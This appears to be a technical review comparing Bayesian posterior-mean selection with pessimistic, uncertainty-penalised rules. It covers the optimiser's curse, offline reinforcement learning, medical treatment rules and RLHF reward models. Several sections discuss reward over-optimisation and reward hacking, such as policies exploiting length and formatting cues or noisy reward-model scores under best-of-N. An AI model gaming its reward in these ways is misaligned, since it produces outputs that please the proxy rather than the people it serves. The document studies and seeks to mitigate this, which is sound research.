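Moon (2026), in *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty*, returns to linear utility, where the rules can differ only in which estimate they use. A government wants to make small changes to its spending on many policies at once. Welfare is linear in each policy's benefit and net cost, so the government needs only the posterior means, but it has published estimates that are each unbiased but noisy. Moon proves that plugging in these estimates can lead to a worse decision than the best achievable one, and that the gap need not close as the number of policies grows if each estimate stays as noisy as before.

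Moon's alternative is empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data. Here, the prior comes from how much the 127 policies in the sample differ after accounting for sampling noise. This method barely changes precise estimates. The Kalamazoo Promise, a college scholarship in Michigan, has an estimated benefit of $1.93 per dollar spent, with a standard error of about 0.6, and two versions of empirical Bayes give $1.97 and $1.92. The estimate for the Hope and Lifetime Learners tax credits is much less precise, at −$42.82 per dollar with a standard error of about 35, and empirical Bayes changes it to $0.94 or $1.12, depending on the version.

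Moon compared the resulting spending rules by adding random noise to split each estimate into two independent parts, one for choosing and one for scoring, and averaging over 1,000 such splits. In all four versions of the problem, the plug-in rule had a negative estimated effect on welfare, between −295 and −674 on Moon's scale, while both empirical Bayes rules had positive effects, between 46 and 410. The plug-in rule did badly partly because it made deep cuts to policies with extreme, unreliable estimates. Moon describes the figures as noisy and treats them as descriptive evidence.

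Another of Moon's results is less encouraging for best-of-N. If the government can back only the most promising policy, the guarantee for the more flexible of the two empirical Bayes methods no longer holds, and in simulations with up to 600 policies its performance did not appear to converge to the optimum. The flexible method estimates posterior means well on average across policies, but not necessarily for each one, and backing only one policy relies on the estimate for that policy. The simpler method, which assumes a normal prior, did converge, but the true prior in those simulations was normal. Best-of-N also picks only one response, and nobody knows the true distribution of response quality.

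### A Bayesian method that did worse

A Bayesian method can still choose treatments badly. Outcome-weighted learning, one of the competing methods in Logan and colleagues' benchmark, learns the treatment rule directly, without an outcome model. It trains a classifier to predict which treatment each trial patient received, giving more weight to patients who did well so that the classifier learns to reproduce the assignments that worked. *Bayesian Outcome Weighted Learning* (Yazzourh and Freeman, 2024) develops a Bayesian version and compares it with the original on simulated patients.

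| Training patients | Original, scenario 1 | Bayesian, scenario 1 | Original, scenario 2 | Bayesian, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 400 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 800 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The figures are the share of test patients given the wrong treatment, averaged over 200 runs. The Bayesian figures use a normal prior, and two other priors did about as badly. In the second scenario, one treatment is right for seven patients in eight, so giving it to everyone would be wrong 12.5% of the time. With 800 training patients, the Bayesian method was wrong about twice as often.

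This is only weak evidence against posterior expected utility, because the method doesn't compute it and has no model of outcomes to average over. Yazzourh and Freeman turn the classifier's loss into a "pseudo-likelihood" by exponentiating its negative, draw classifier coefficients from the resulting posterior, and plug in their mean. The posterior's spread depends on the units of the outcome, so multiplying every outcome by ten would narrow the posterior without adding information.

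Yazzourh and Freeman suspect that better tuning would help. They defend the method because it shows which recommendations are doubtful. In their example, the wrongly treated patients were concentrated near the boundary between the two treatments, where the method was least certain. Mistakes there also do the least harm, but a misclassification rate weights all mistakes equally. Still, the original method gave better recommendations at every sample size.

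### When the model itself is wrong

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, examine plug-in rules without using a prior. They consider a clinician who chooses between surveillance and aggressive treatment, where aggressive treatment is better if the probability of illness exceeds some threshold. US guidelines for preventing breast cancer use such thresholds, and one recommends considering medication when a patient's predicted five-year risk is above 1.66%. Dominitz and Manski score each combination of prediction model and threshold by its maximum regret, the largest expected welfare loss in any state of the world the clinician considers possible.

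If the model is correct and the thresholds are right, maximum regret goes to zero as the sample grows. This holds for any patient welfare function, so one person can estimate the probabilities and another can choose the treatments without loss.

Wrong models do much worse. In one computation there are four equally common types of patient, and aggressive treatment is worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 (untreated illness) to 1 (health without treatment). With no data, the best achievable maximum regret is 0.50. With unlimited data and the threshold that would be right for a correct model, a linear model has a maximum regret of 0.34 and a logistic model 0.31. Estimating a separate probability for each type, which is correct by construction, gives a maximum regret of 0.04 with 40 patients. The logistic model's maximum regret falls to 0.05 if the clinician knows that risk rises steadily across the four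 types.

Even perfect predictions can lead to poor treatment decisions if the threshold is badly chosen. When the value of aggressive treatment varied between types, applying the best single threshold to everyone gave a maximum regret of 0.28, compared with 0.20 for a clinician who had no data but took those differences into account.

Averaging over a posterior would not correct the wrong models. Welfare in this problem is linear in the probability of illness, so the posterior rule is a plug-in rule that uses the posterior mean. As data accumulate, the posterior of a wrong model normally narrows around the parameter value that fits best, and soon there is almost no uncertainty left to average over. Similarly, if a reward model cannot represent what makes an answer good, more comparisons would narrow its posterior around the wrong function.

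## The case that posterior expected reward is enough

When the prior and the model are right, a system can search any number of options for the highest posterior mean, and the option it finds will on average be worth exactly what the posterior predicted. This property is directly relevant to over-optimisation, and ordinary estimates lack it even when each is unbiased.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied what happens when someone picks the alternative with the highest estimated value. In one of their examples, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with a normal error of standard deviation one. The largest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that alternative and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85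 on average.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about the article, gives a short proof of the general result. Let μ_i be the true value of option i and v_i an unbiased estimate of it. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that really is best. Then v_k is at least v_m, and μ_k is at most μ_m, so

$$\mu_k - v_k \;\le\; \mu_m - v_m$$

The right side averages zero, because m does not depend on the estimates and its estimate is unbiased. The left side, the chooser's surprise, therefore averages zero or less, and strictly less than zero whenever the estimates might lead to the wrong choice.

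The curse is weaker when the options really differ, since the estimates then tend to identify the best one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some of Smith and Winkler's simulated figures, but this pattern remained. Companies face the same problem when they run many A/B tests and launch the features that tested best. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues point out in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) that the estimated effects of those features are often too high.

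### Why selection does not bias a posterior mean

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank the options by their posterior means. Write V for all the estimates together and μ̂_i = E[μ_i | V] for the posterior mean of option i, and let k now be the option with the highest posterior mean. The average surprise is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_k - \hat\mu_k] = \mathbb{E}_V\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\mu_k \mid V] - \hat\mu_k\,\big] = \mathbb{E}_V[\hat\mu_k - \hat\mu_k] = 0$$

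The first step averages over the true values given the estimates, and then over the estimates. The estimates determine k, and the posterior mean of option k is by definition the average of its true value given those estimates. The posterior mean already accounts for all the data, including the fact that option k came top, so learning that fact gives no reason to revise it.

This argument doesn't depend on the number of options, so if it holds for best-of-N with 5 drafts, it also holds with 60,000. It also covers reinforcement learning, where the options are whole policies and the μ_i are their values. On the first view, this answers the worry that averaging gives too little protection when a system searches extensively.

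The posterior rule also makes better choices. If j is the option that some other rule picks from the same data, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_k] - \mathbb{E}[\mu_j] = \mathbb{E}_V[\hat\mu_k - \hat\mu_j] \ge 0$$

because k has the highest posterior mean for every possible V. No other use of the same estimates does better on average.

### How much the correction changes

Suppose the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is the true value plus independent noise with variance 1. The posterior mean is the score multiplied by the ratio of the prior variance to the total variance, which is one half here.

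| Candidates | Average top score | Average true value of that candidate | Average true value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With 100 candidates, the winner's score exceeds its true reward by about 1.77 points on average. The Bayesian correction in this case is to halve every score, which removes the average gap but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the system returns the same candidate as before. That choice did not need correcting, because more candidates still lead to better winners.

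Shrinkage can change which candidate is chosen when some scores are noisier than others. A score of 4 with noise variance 4 shrinks to 4 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.8. A score of 1.5 with noise variance 0.25 shrinks only to 1.5 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.2. The plug-in rule therefore selects the first candidate, while the posterior rule selects the second.

This effect can be large. If 50 candidates have noise variance 4 and another 50 have noise variance 0.25, the candidate with the highest raw score nearly always comes from the noisier group, and its true value averages about 1.0. The candidate with the highest posterior mean usually comes from the less noisy group, and its true value averages about 2.0.

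A reward model with a good posterior would treat unusual responses like the noisy candidates. Few of the annotators' comparisons bear on such a response, so its score would shrink most of the way back to the prior mean. On the first view, this shrinkage makes a separate penalty for uncertainty unnecessary. The argument requires the prior mean to be a modest score, because shrinkage pulls a poorly supported response towards that score and never past it. It also requires a real prior. Averaging an ensemble trained by maximum likelihood reduces the noise that differs between members, but it doesn't pull poorly supported scores back towards a prior mean.

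The prior also has to match how the true values vary. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out, the proof that selection biases raw estimates but not posterior means assumes that the true values are drawn from the chooser's prior. The proof therefore doesn't conflict with the fact that a very flat prior makes posterior means almost the same as the raw estimates. If the chooser's prior is flatter than the real distribution, some of the curse remains.

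In the example with 100 candidates, a chooser who thinks the true values have variance 4 multiplies each score by 0.8 instead of 0.5. The winner's predicted value is then 2.84, but its real value is still 1.77. The same mistake reverses the choice between the two candidates with unequal noise. The score of 4 shrinks to 2.0 and the score of 1.5 to 1.41, so the noisy candidate wins again.

Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior for people who don't know how the true values vary. It shrinks each estimate towards a weighted average of a general prior mean and the mean of the estimates. A year later, another article proposed a similar hierarchical analysis and went almost unnoticed, as one of its authors recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Moon's empirical Bayes method for government spending uses the same idea.

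### A proof that pessimism does worse on average

The strongest formal support for the first view comes from work on recommendation and advertising. A recommender system logs what it showed each user and how the user responded, and its operator wants to use these logs to find a better policy without running new experiments. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of choosing actions using such data. The greedy policy, which is the same as the posterior rule, takes the action with the highest posterior mean reward. The pessimistic policy subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each posterior mean and takes the action with the highest result.

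They judge a policy π̂ by its Bayesian suboptimality. This is the value it loses compared with the best policy π*, averaged over problems f that follow the prior and over the data sets those problems produce:

$$\mathrm{BSO}(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi^*, f) - V(\hat\pi, f)\big]$$

The greedy policy has the lowest possible Bayesian suboptimality. For any case x and any data set, no action has a higher posterior expected reward than the greedy one. If the true f follows the prior, the posterior expected reward equals the average true reward given the data. Averaging over cases and data sets preserves this inequality, so no policy learned from the same data, including any pessimistic policy, can do better on average. The inequality also holds for each data set separately, so the result does not rely on good data sets compensating for bad ones.

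Aouali and colleagues also bound how much the greedy policy loses. They split the loss into the amount by which the posterior mean underestimates the best action's reward and the amount by which it overestimates the chosen action's reward. The second part averages zero, for the same reason as in Smith and Winkler's remedy. The first part averages at most a constant times the average posterior standard deviation of the best action's reward. The greedy policy can therefore lose a lot if the data contain little information about the best action, but overestimated actions add nothing to the bound, however many there are.

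Much of the paper is about reducing that standard deviation when there are thousands of actions. If each action has a separate prior, an action that never appears in the logs keeps its prior unchanged. Aouali and colleagues let actions share hidden parameters, so data on one action also improve estimates for similar ones. For example, a film's appeal might depend on its mix of themes, or a drug's effect on its ingredients and their doses.

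They tested the method on simulated problems with up to 100,000 actions, and on a simulation built from a million film ratings. The shared structure was not built into the film simulation, so they estimated it by sorting the films into five clusters. In both settings, their method beat the alternatives, including a Bayesian model that gave each action its own prior.

None of those alternatives was a pessimistic policy, so the claim that greedy choice beats pessimism rests on the proof, which assumes that the true problem is drawn from the prior. Aouali's doctoral thesis, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), repeats the result and calls guarantees under a wrong prior an open question, though it reports that the method performed well in experiments where the prior was wrong. One chapter of the thesis recommends pessimism for a different kind of estimator, which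 reweights the logged rewards instead of modelling them. Worst-case criteria, which judge a policy by the least favourable problem instead of the average, also favour pessimism.

Uehara and Sun obtained a similar result for reinforcement learning in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline RL* (2021). Their main algorithm is pessimistic and judges a policy by the worst model of the environment consistent with the data. They also give a Bayesian algorithm that repeatedly draws a model from the posterior and improves the policy slightly within it. Because each improvement is small, the policy depends on many draws and can't exploit the errors of any single one. This algorithm has no penalty for uncertainty, yet the policy it learns is nearly optimal on average over the prior, even when the data cover only some of the possible states and actions.

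### Calibrated beliefs and Goodhart's law

AI safety researchers have made the same argument in more general terms. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. Reward over-optimisation is an example. The *AISC team report*, by participants in the 2023 AI Safety Camp, considers an agent that sees only a proxy for the true utility. The report argues that if the agent has well-calibrated beliefs about how the two are related, it should simply maximise expected utility. Its beliefs already account for the proxy's errors, so it will avoid Goodhart's law as well as anyone could with the same information.

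This argument covers cases where true quality falls as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues argued that noise can't make the gold score fall, but they were considering normal noise with the same variance everywhere. In one of the AISC team's examples, the noise's standard deviation varies between actions, and the agent doesn't know which actions are noisy. The highest proxy values then belong mostly to actions with very noisy scores, so the expected true value drops back towards the prior mean.

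In a simpler version, suppose true values again have mean 0 and variance 1. 95% of candidates have reliable scores, with noise variance 0.25, and the other 5% have unreliable scores, with noise variance 25.

| Score | Probability that the score is reliable | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.52 |
| 3 | 74% | 1.80 |
| 4 | 16% | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.22 |

A true value of 5 would be very unusual, so a score of 5 is far more likely to come from a large error. A system that always takes the highest score will do worse once it samples enough candidates to find scores of 4 and 5. The posterior rule ranks a candidate that scores 3 above those, without any added pessimism, because its model includes the large errors.

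That last condition matters because someone who assumed that every score was reliable would multiply the score of 5 by 0.8, expect a true value of 4, and choose the candidate worth 0.22 on average. The calculation would be Bayesian, but the over-optimisation would be as bad as under the plug-in rule.

The AISC team concede that an agent cannot have the ideal beliefs in practice, because priors are hard to specify and exact updating takes too much computation. It has to maximise expected utility under approximate beliefs, which makes that expectation a proxy too, so Goodhart's law can also apply to it. They illustrate this with a simulation that mixes safe actions, whose proxy values track their true values, with unsafe ones, whose proxy values are only weakly related to their true values. An agent that knows the true relationship avoids the unsafe actions, but Goodhart's law reappears when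 the agent has to rely on an estimate of it. Adding beliefs about how wrong the first beliefs might be doesn't solve the problem, because the added beliefs are approximate too.

They also explain that the prior is so important for this kind of problem because the best actions usually lie away from the region where the designers have plenty of data, and the agent's beliefs there come mostly from the prior. A good prior would have to include what the designers know about where the proxy stops working, and the team admit they are confused about what a correct prior would look like.

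### A reward model with a sparse prior

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to put a useful prior into the reward model itself. An ordinary reward model takes the language model's internal features of a response, multiplies each by a positive or negative weight, and adds up the results. The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) first turns those features into 1,024 factors that can't be negative. The score is a weighted sum of the factors, with weights that can't be negative either:

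$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{1024} \theta_k(x, y)\, \Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\; \Phi_k \ge 0$$

θ_k is the strength of factor k in the response, and Φ_k is the weight of that factor across all responses. The prior on each makes values near zero the most probable. A factor should therefore keep a substantial weight only if it helps to explain many of the annotators' choices, and the hope is that misleading cues such as length will lose theirs. Exact posteriors are out of reach, so the network learns an approximate distribution for each factor and weight. This adds only 1.3% to the training time of a model with 8 billion parameters, whereas an ensemble requires training several models.

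At each training step, the score is computed from one random draw of the factors and weights. Duan and colleagues do not say how the score is computed from the posterior after training. If it is the posterior mean, any advantage comes from better estimates. If it is a fresh draw for each response, best-of-N will favour responses with lucky draws, which would bring back the optimiser's curse. The experiments therefore test a Bayesian-trained reward model, but may not test selection by posterior expected reward.

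In the main comparison, each method fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 2B, on 40,000 human or AI preference pairs. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scores the right response higher. The first column uses held-out pairs from the same data set, and the others use separate benchmarks.

| Reward model | Held-out pairs | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
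| Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Average of three ordinary models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| InfoRM | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| BNRM | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |

BNRM improves on the ordinary model by 5 to 13 points, while averaging three ordinary models gains at most 2. InfoRM, which compresses the model's features to discard those irrelevant to preferences, gets much of the same improvement without a prior over reward functions. With ten times as much data and the newer Gemma 2 model, BNRM's lead over the ordinary model shrinks to 2 to 3 points, and InfoRM does better on RewardBench. One would expect this if the prior mattered most when data are scarce. BNRM is also robust to bad labels, beating the ordinary model by up to 16.7 points when 40% of the training labels are reversed.

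It is less clear that the prior is responsible for the improvement. Bayes' theorem would give the prior on each response's factors a weight of one in the training objective, but Duan and colleagues use 0.00001, the weight that worked best in their tests. When they cut it a further tenfold, average accuracy across four data sets was the lowest of any setting they tried, but accuracy on RewardBench was about the same as before, at 72.7%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the non-negative design and the random draws during training.

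The clearest sign that BNRM is harder to exploit is that its scores correlate less with response length. Duan and colleagues tested difficult pairs in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.488 for the ordinary model and 0.123 for BNRM. However, accuracy on those pairs rose by only 2.7 points, from 33.6% to about 36%. Random guessing would give 50%, so BNRM still scores the longer, better-formatted response higher most of the time.

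A related problem is that one of the factors with the largest weights responds most strongly to a stock refusal to answer "How do I blow up a balloon?" Neither factors nor weights can be negative, so no draw from the posterior can count this factor against a response, and averaging over the draws doesn't correct the mistake.

To test best-of-N, Duan and colleagues drew up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and used a larger gold model to score the ones each reward model chose. On Gemma 2, the gold score of the ordinary reward model's choices declined as N grew, while BNRM's choices kept their advantage, as the first view predicts. But the gold model was trained on the same collection of preferences as the reward models, so any bias in that collection could affect both.

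They also used the reward model to train two 8-billion-parameter language models with reinforcement learning, then tested the models on eight benchmarks. The published averages show gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the original models, but these averages don't match the published scores for the individual benchmarks. Averaging those scores gives the following.

| Language model | Original, as published | Original, recomputed | After training with BNRM | Gain, recomputed |
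|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.83 | 67.51 | 74.98 | 7.47 |
| OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B | 55.68 | 62.08 | 62.25 | 0.17 |

The first model's gain comes almost entirely from the trivia test TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%, and the reading test RACE. A short run of reinforcement learning is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so it may mostly have changed how the model formats its answers. For the second model, four of the five competing methods have higher recomputed averages than BNRM.

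Two human experts compared the trained Llama model with the original on 50 prompts. On average, they preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the original 31% of the time, and the rest were ties. One expert preferred the original in 42% of cases and the other in 20%. GPT-4.1, judging a larger set, preferred the trained model 50% of the time and the original 22%. These comparisons suggest that training with BNRM improved the answers. But the original model had none of this training, so an ordinary reward model might have produced the same improvement.

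## The case for penalising uncertainty

Aouali and colleagues prove that the posterior rule does best on average, but only if the true problem is drawn from the chooser's prior. Nobody knows the right prior over reward functions for language, so supporters of pessimism look for a guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing it. They usually rank options by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a margin that grows with its uncertainty.

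### What a lower bound guarantees

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyses this rule for offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy only from a fixed set of recorded decisions. In the paper's simplest case, the data contain N(a) trials of each option a, with noise of standard deviation one. The average result μ̂(a) is unbiased and has variance 1/N(a). A greedy rule takes the option with the highest average, so it suffers from the optimiser's curse and often picks an option with only one or two lucky trials.

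Now let Γ(a) be a margin for each option, wide enough that with high probability every estimate lies within its margin of the truth. The pessimistic rule picks the option k with the highest lower bound μ̂(a) − Γ(a). Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give a one-line proof of what follows, which they regard as folklore. With a star for the best option,

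$$\mu_* - \mu_k \;\le\; \mu_* - (\hat\mu_k - \Gamma_k) \;\le\; \mu_* - (\hat\mu_* - \Gamma_*) \;\le\; 2\,\Gamma_*$$

The first step holds because option k is worth at least its lower bound. The second holds because no option has a higher lower bound than k, and the third because the best option's estimate is at most Γ_* too low. The loss is therefore at most twice the best option's margin, however wide the other options' margins are. Thousands of poorly tested bad options do no harm, because a wide margin only lowers their ranking.

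Suppose the data contain 100 trials of an option worth 0.5 and one trial each of 1,000 worthless options. The highest of the 1,000 results averages 3.24, so the greedy rule almost always picks a worthless option. Xiao and colleagues use the margin √(2 log(k/δ)/N(a)), where k is the number of options, δ is the allowed probability of failure and N(a) is the number of trials of option a. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.45 for one trial and 0.445 for 100 trials. The worthless option with the highest result then has a lower bound of about −1.2, compared with about 0.06 for the good option, so the pessimistic rule picks the good option.

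The posterior rule can also choose the good option, but only with a suitable prior. If each option's value has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the luckiest worthless option has a posterior mean of about 1.6, well above the good option's 0.5. The order reverses only if the prior variance is below about 0.17. The pessimistic rule needs no such prior. But if one of the 1,000 barely tested options were really worth 3, its lower bound would typically be about −1.5, and the rule would reject it along with the rest.

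Jin and colleagues extend the guarantee to sequences of decisions in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. The margin in this setting is a multiple of the posterior standard deviation from a Bayesian linear regression, so a posterior can supply the margin that pessimism needs. They also prove that for any learning method there is some problem in which its expected loss is at least a constant fraction of the uncertainty about the best policy's decisions. Pessimism matches this lower bound up to factors that depend mainly on the number of features and stages.

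### Average loss and worst-case loss

These results are consistent with Aouali and colleagues' proof, which concerns the loss averaged over the prior. The posterior rule may still have a large loss on a problem that has low probability under the prior, whereas the pessimistic guarantee limits the loss on each problem, whatever the prior. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) calls relying on lower bounds "inherently flawed" when the aim is to minimise Bayesian regret, and proposes minimising upper bounds on that regret directly.

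A developer who answers millions of prompts still has a reason to care about bad cases, even when each answer matters little. The average in the proof is taken over possible reward functions, not over prompts, and the developer trains one reward model, or one ensemble, and uses it for every prompt. If it scores confident nonsense too highly, it will do so in millions of answers, and those errors won't cancel out.

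### Three scores from one posterior

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) examine how large the penalty should be. They start from a reward model that gives each response a distribution of possible rewards, with mean μ and variance σ², and look for the single score that should replace the reward in the KL-penalised objective. That score depends on which quantity one averages.

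Averaging the reward itself gives μ, because the objective is linear in the reward. But the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), and one could average that factor instead. Hahami and colleagues justify this by treating the choice of policy as a problem of inference. They imagine an event, "this response is optimal", that has probability exp(r/β) once the rewards are shifted so that the highest is zero. Bayes' theorem, with the reference policy as the prior, then gives the usual exponential formula. When r is uncertain, the average of exp(r/β) takes its place, which amounts to using the score

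$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The second equality holds when the posterior is normal, because the average of exp(tr) is then exp(tμ + t²σ²/2), with t = 1/β. Uncertainty now counts in a response's favour, because the exponential function is convex.

For the pessimistic score, Hahami and colleagues introduce an adversary who replaces the posterior p with a less favourable distribution Q but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between them:

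$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}} = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The algebra is the same as for the optimal policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary's best choice is proportional to p(r) exp(−r/β). For a normal posterior, this lowers the mean by σ²/β, and the adversary's penalty offsets half of that, so the net reduction is σ²/(2β).

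Suppose β = 0.5. Response A has mean reward 1.0 and variance 0.1, and response B has mean 1.2 and variance 1.0. The last column shows how the trained policy would divide its probability between A and B if the reference policy made them equally likely.

| What the score averages | Score of A | Score of B | Resulting preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward | 1.0 | 1.2 | B, 1.5 to 1 |
| exp(r/β) | 1.1 | 2.2 | B, 9 to 1 |
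| The reward, against an adversary | 0.9 | 0.2 | A, 4 to 1 |

All three rows use the same posterior. If the posterior is right, B is better by 0.2 on average, and choosing by the pessimistic score gives up that 0.2 for a more predictable result. A larger β reduces the adversary's influence, and above β = 2.25 the pessimistic score is also higher for B.

Ranking responses by the pessimistic score is the same as ranking them by the posterior average of −exp(−r/β), a concave utility. In a single choice such as best-of-N, this kind of pessimism is therefore the posterior rule applied to a risk-averse utility. The disagreement between the two views is then about whether a point of reward lost should count for more than a point gained.

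The formula also covers three rules that Coste and colleagues proposed in 2024 for combining an ensemble of reward models. As β grows, the adversary can change less, and the score approaches the ensemble's mean. As β approaches zero, the score approaches the lowest score any member gives. For values of β between these limits, if the posterior is normal, the score is the mean minus λ times the variance. Coste and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune, whereas Hahami and colleagues derive λ = 1/(2β).

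The variance penalty can be too large when the ensemble's scores aren't close to normal. Suppose eight of ten members score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −1. With β = 5, the exact formula and the variance penalty both give 1.24. With β = 0.25, the exact formula gives −0.6, but the variance penalty gives −1.8, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because it is hard to infer the rest of the distribution from a few members. Even the variance is hard to estimate from five members, with a typical relative error of about 71%.

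The paper is theoretical, with one illustrative figure and no experiments. The theory also doesn't determine how large the penalty should be. One β controls how far the policy may move from the reference policy, and a second β controls how far the adversary may move from the posterior. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity but say they could differ.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

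Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) combined a posterior over rewards with risk aversion in *Inverse Reward Design*, before anyone trained ensembles for language models. In their setup, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot with certain training environments in mind. They treat the written function as evidence about what the engineer wants, and assume the engineer is more likely to write a function if it produces better behaviour in those environments, by the engineer's true standard. The posterior therefore remains wide for anything those environments don't contain.

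Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a grid world whose training map contains dirt, grass and a target to reach. The test map is 5% lava. The training map has no lava, so the evidence does not change the prior on the reward for crossing it. If that prior is centred on zero, a robot that maximises expected reward treats lava as harmless and drives through it whenever that is quicker. They observe that planning with the mean would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". Instead, they draw a set of reward functions from the posterior and choose the path whose lowest reward across the set is highest.

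Robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This held even when no feature marked lava and the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square. All the methods did worse when the written reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a follow-up that combines reward functions written for separate environments, returned to planning with the posterior mean for simplicity, and acknowledges that this "disregards reward uncertainty".

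A supporter of posterior expected reward could reply that the robot had a bad prior. If unfamiliar terrain is usually dangerous, the prior mean for lava should be negative, and then the posterior rule avoids lava too. Pessimism makes the robot avoid lava without anyone having to specify that prior, but it also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold".

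They also found a problem that affects reward-model ensembles. A worst-case rule needs a reference point, because preference data determine only the differences between scores. Suppose one reward model scores response A at 3 and B at 1, while another scores A at 2 and B at 2.5. A's lowest score is 2 and B's is 1, so the rule picks A. Now subtract each model's score for B from both of its scores, which leaves its preferences unchanged. A now scores 2 and −0.5, and B scores 0 in both models, so the rule picks B, although A has the higher average score both before and after the change.

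Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points, and the average features of behaviour in the training environment worked best. They also got more robust behaviour by choosing the worst reward function separately at each step than by choosing one for the whole path. They attribute this to small samples, which may not include any single function that penalises every dangerous terrain. A reward-model ensemble with three or five members could have the same problem.

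### Pessimism in treatment rules

Medical statisticians have also added pessimism to Bayesian treatment rules. Overlap often fails in hospital records, because doctors avoid certain treatments for certain patients. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for treatment in stages. It starts from a practical weakness of Jin and colleagues' rule, whose margin contains a constant that the analyst has to choose. In an example with two treatments, a small constant gave too little protection when most patients had received the same treatment, and a large one penalised too much when the data were balanced.

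Zhou and colleagues let the posterior set the margin. They fit a Bayesian model with parameters w, either a linear model or a neural network, and approximate its posterior by a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance Σ. They draw 10,000 parameter vectors from it and keep those inside the region that holds 90% or 95% of the probability:

$$(w - \hat w)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (w - \hat w) \;\le\; \chi^2_{1-\alpha}(p)$$

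Here p is the number of parameters, and the right side is the corresponding quantile of the chi-squared distribution. The lower bound for each patient and treatment is the lowest prediction among the remaining draws, and the rule picks the treatment with the highest lower bound. With several stages, the method uses the highest lower bound at each stage as the outcome to predict at the previous stage.

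The guarantee applies only if the model is correctly specified, meaning that it can represent the truth. In that case, as the numbers of patients and draws grow, the bounds hold for all patients and treatments at once with the chosen probability. The average loss then depends only on the error for the best treatment, as in Jin and colleagues' theorem. For a linear model with n patients, this loss is at most proportional to √(p/n).

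The number of draws also matters more than the theory implies, because in large models it partly determines how pessimistic the rule is. In a linear model with 100 parameters, the exact 95% bound lies about 11 posterior standard deviations below the mean prediction, but the lowest of 10,000 random draws lies only about 3.9 below it. The rule becomes more pessimistic only gradually as the number of draws increases, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that their results were not very sensitive to this number.

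The new method was compared with Jin and colleagues' rule and with a version without pessimism, using 500 to 3,000 simulated patients and 50 repetitions. When the data were very uneven, both pessimistic rules beat the version without pessimism. When the data were balanced, Jin and colleagues' rule penalised too much in the one-stage problems, while the new method did about as well as the version without pessimism. In the two-stage problems, the new method beat Jin and colleagues' rule every time, partly because their rule used a linear model that probably didn't fit.

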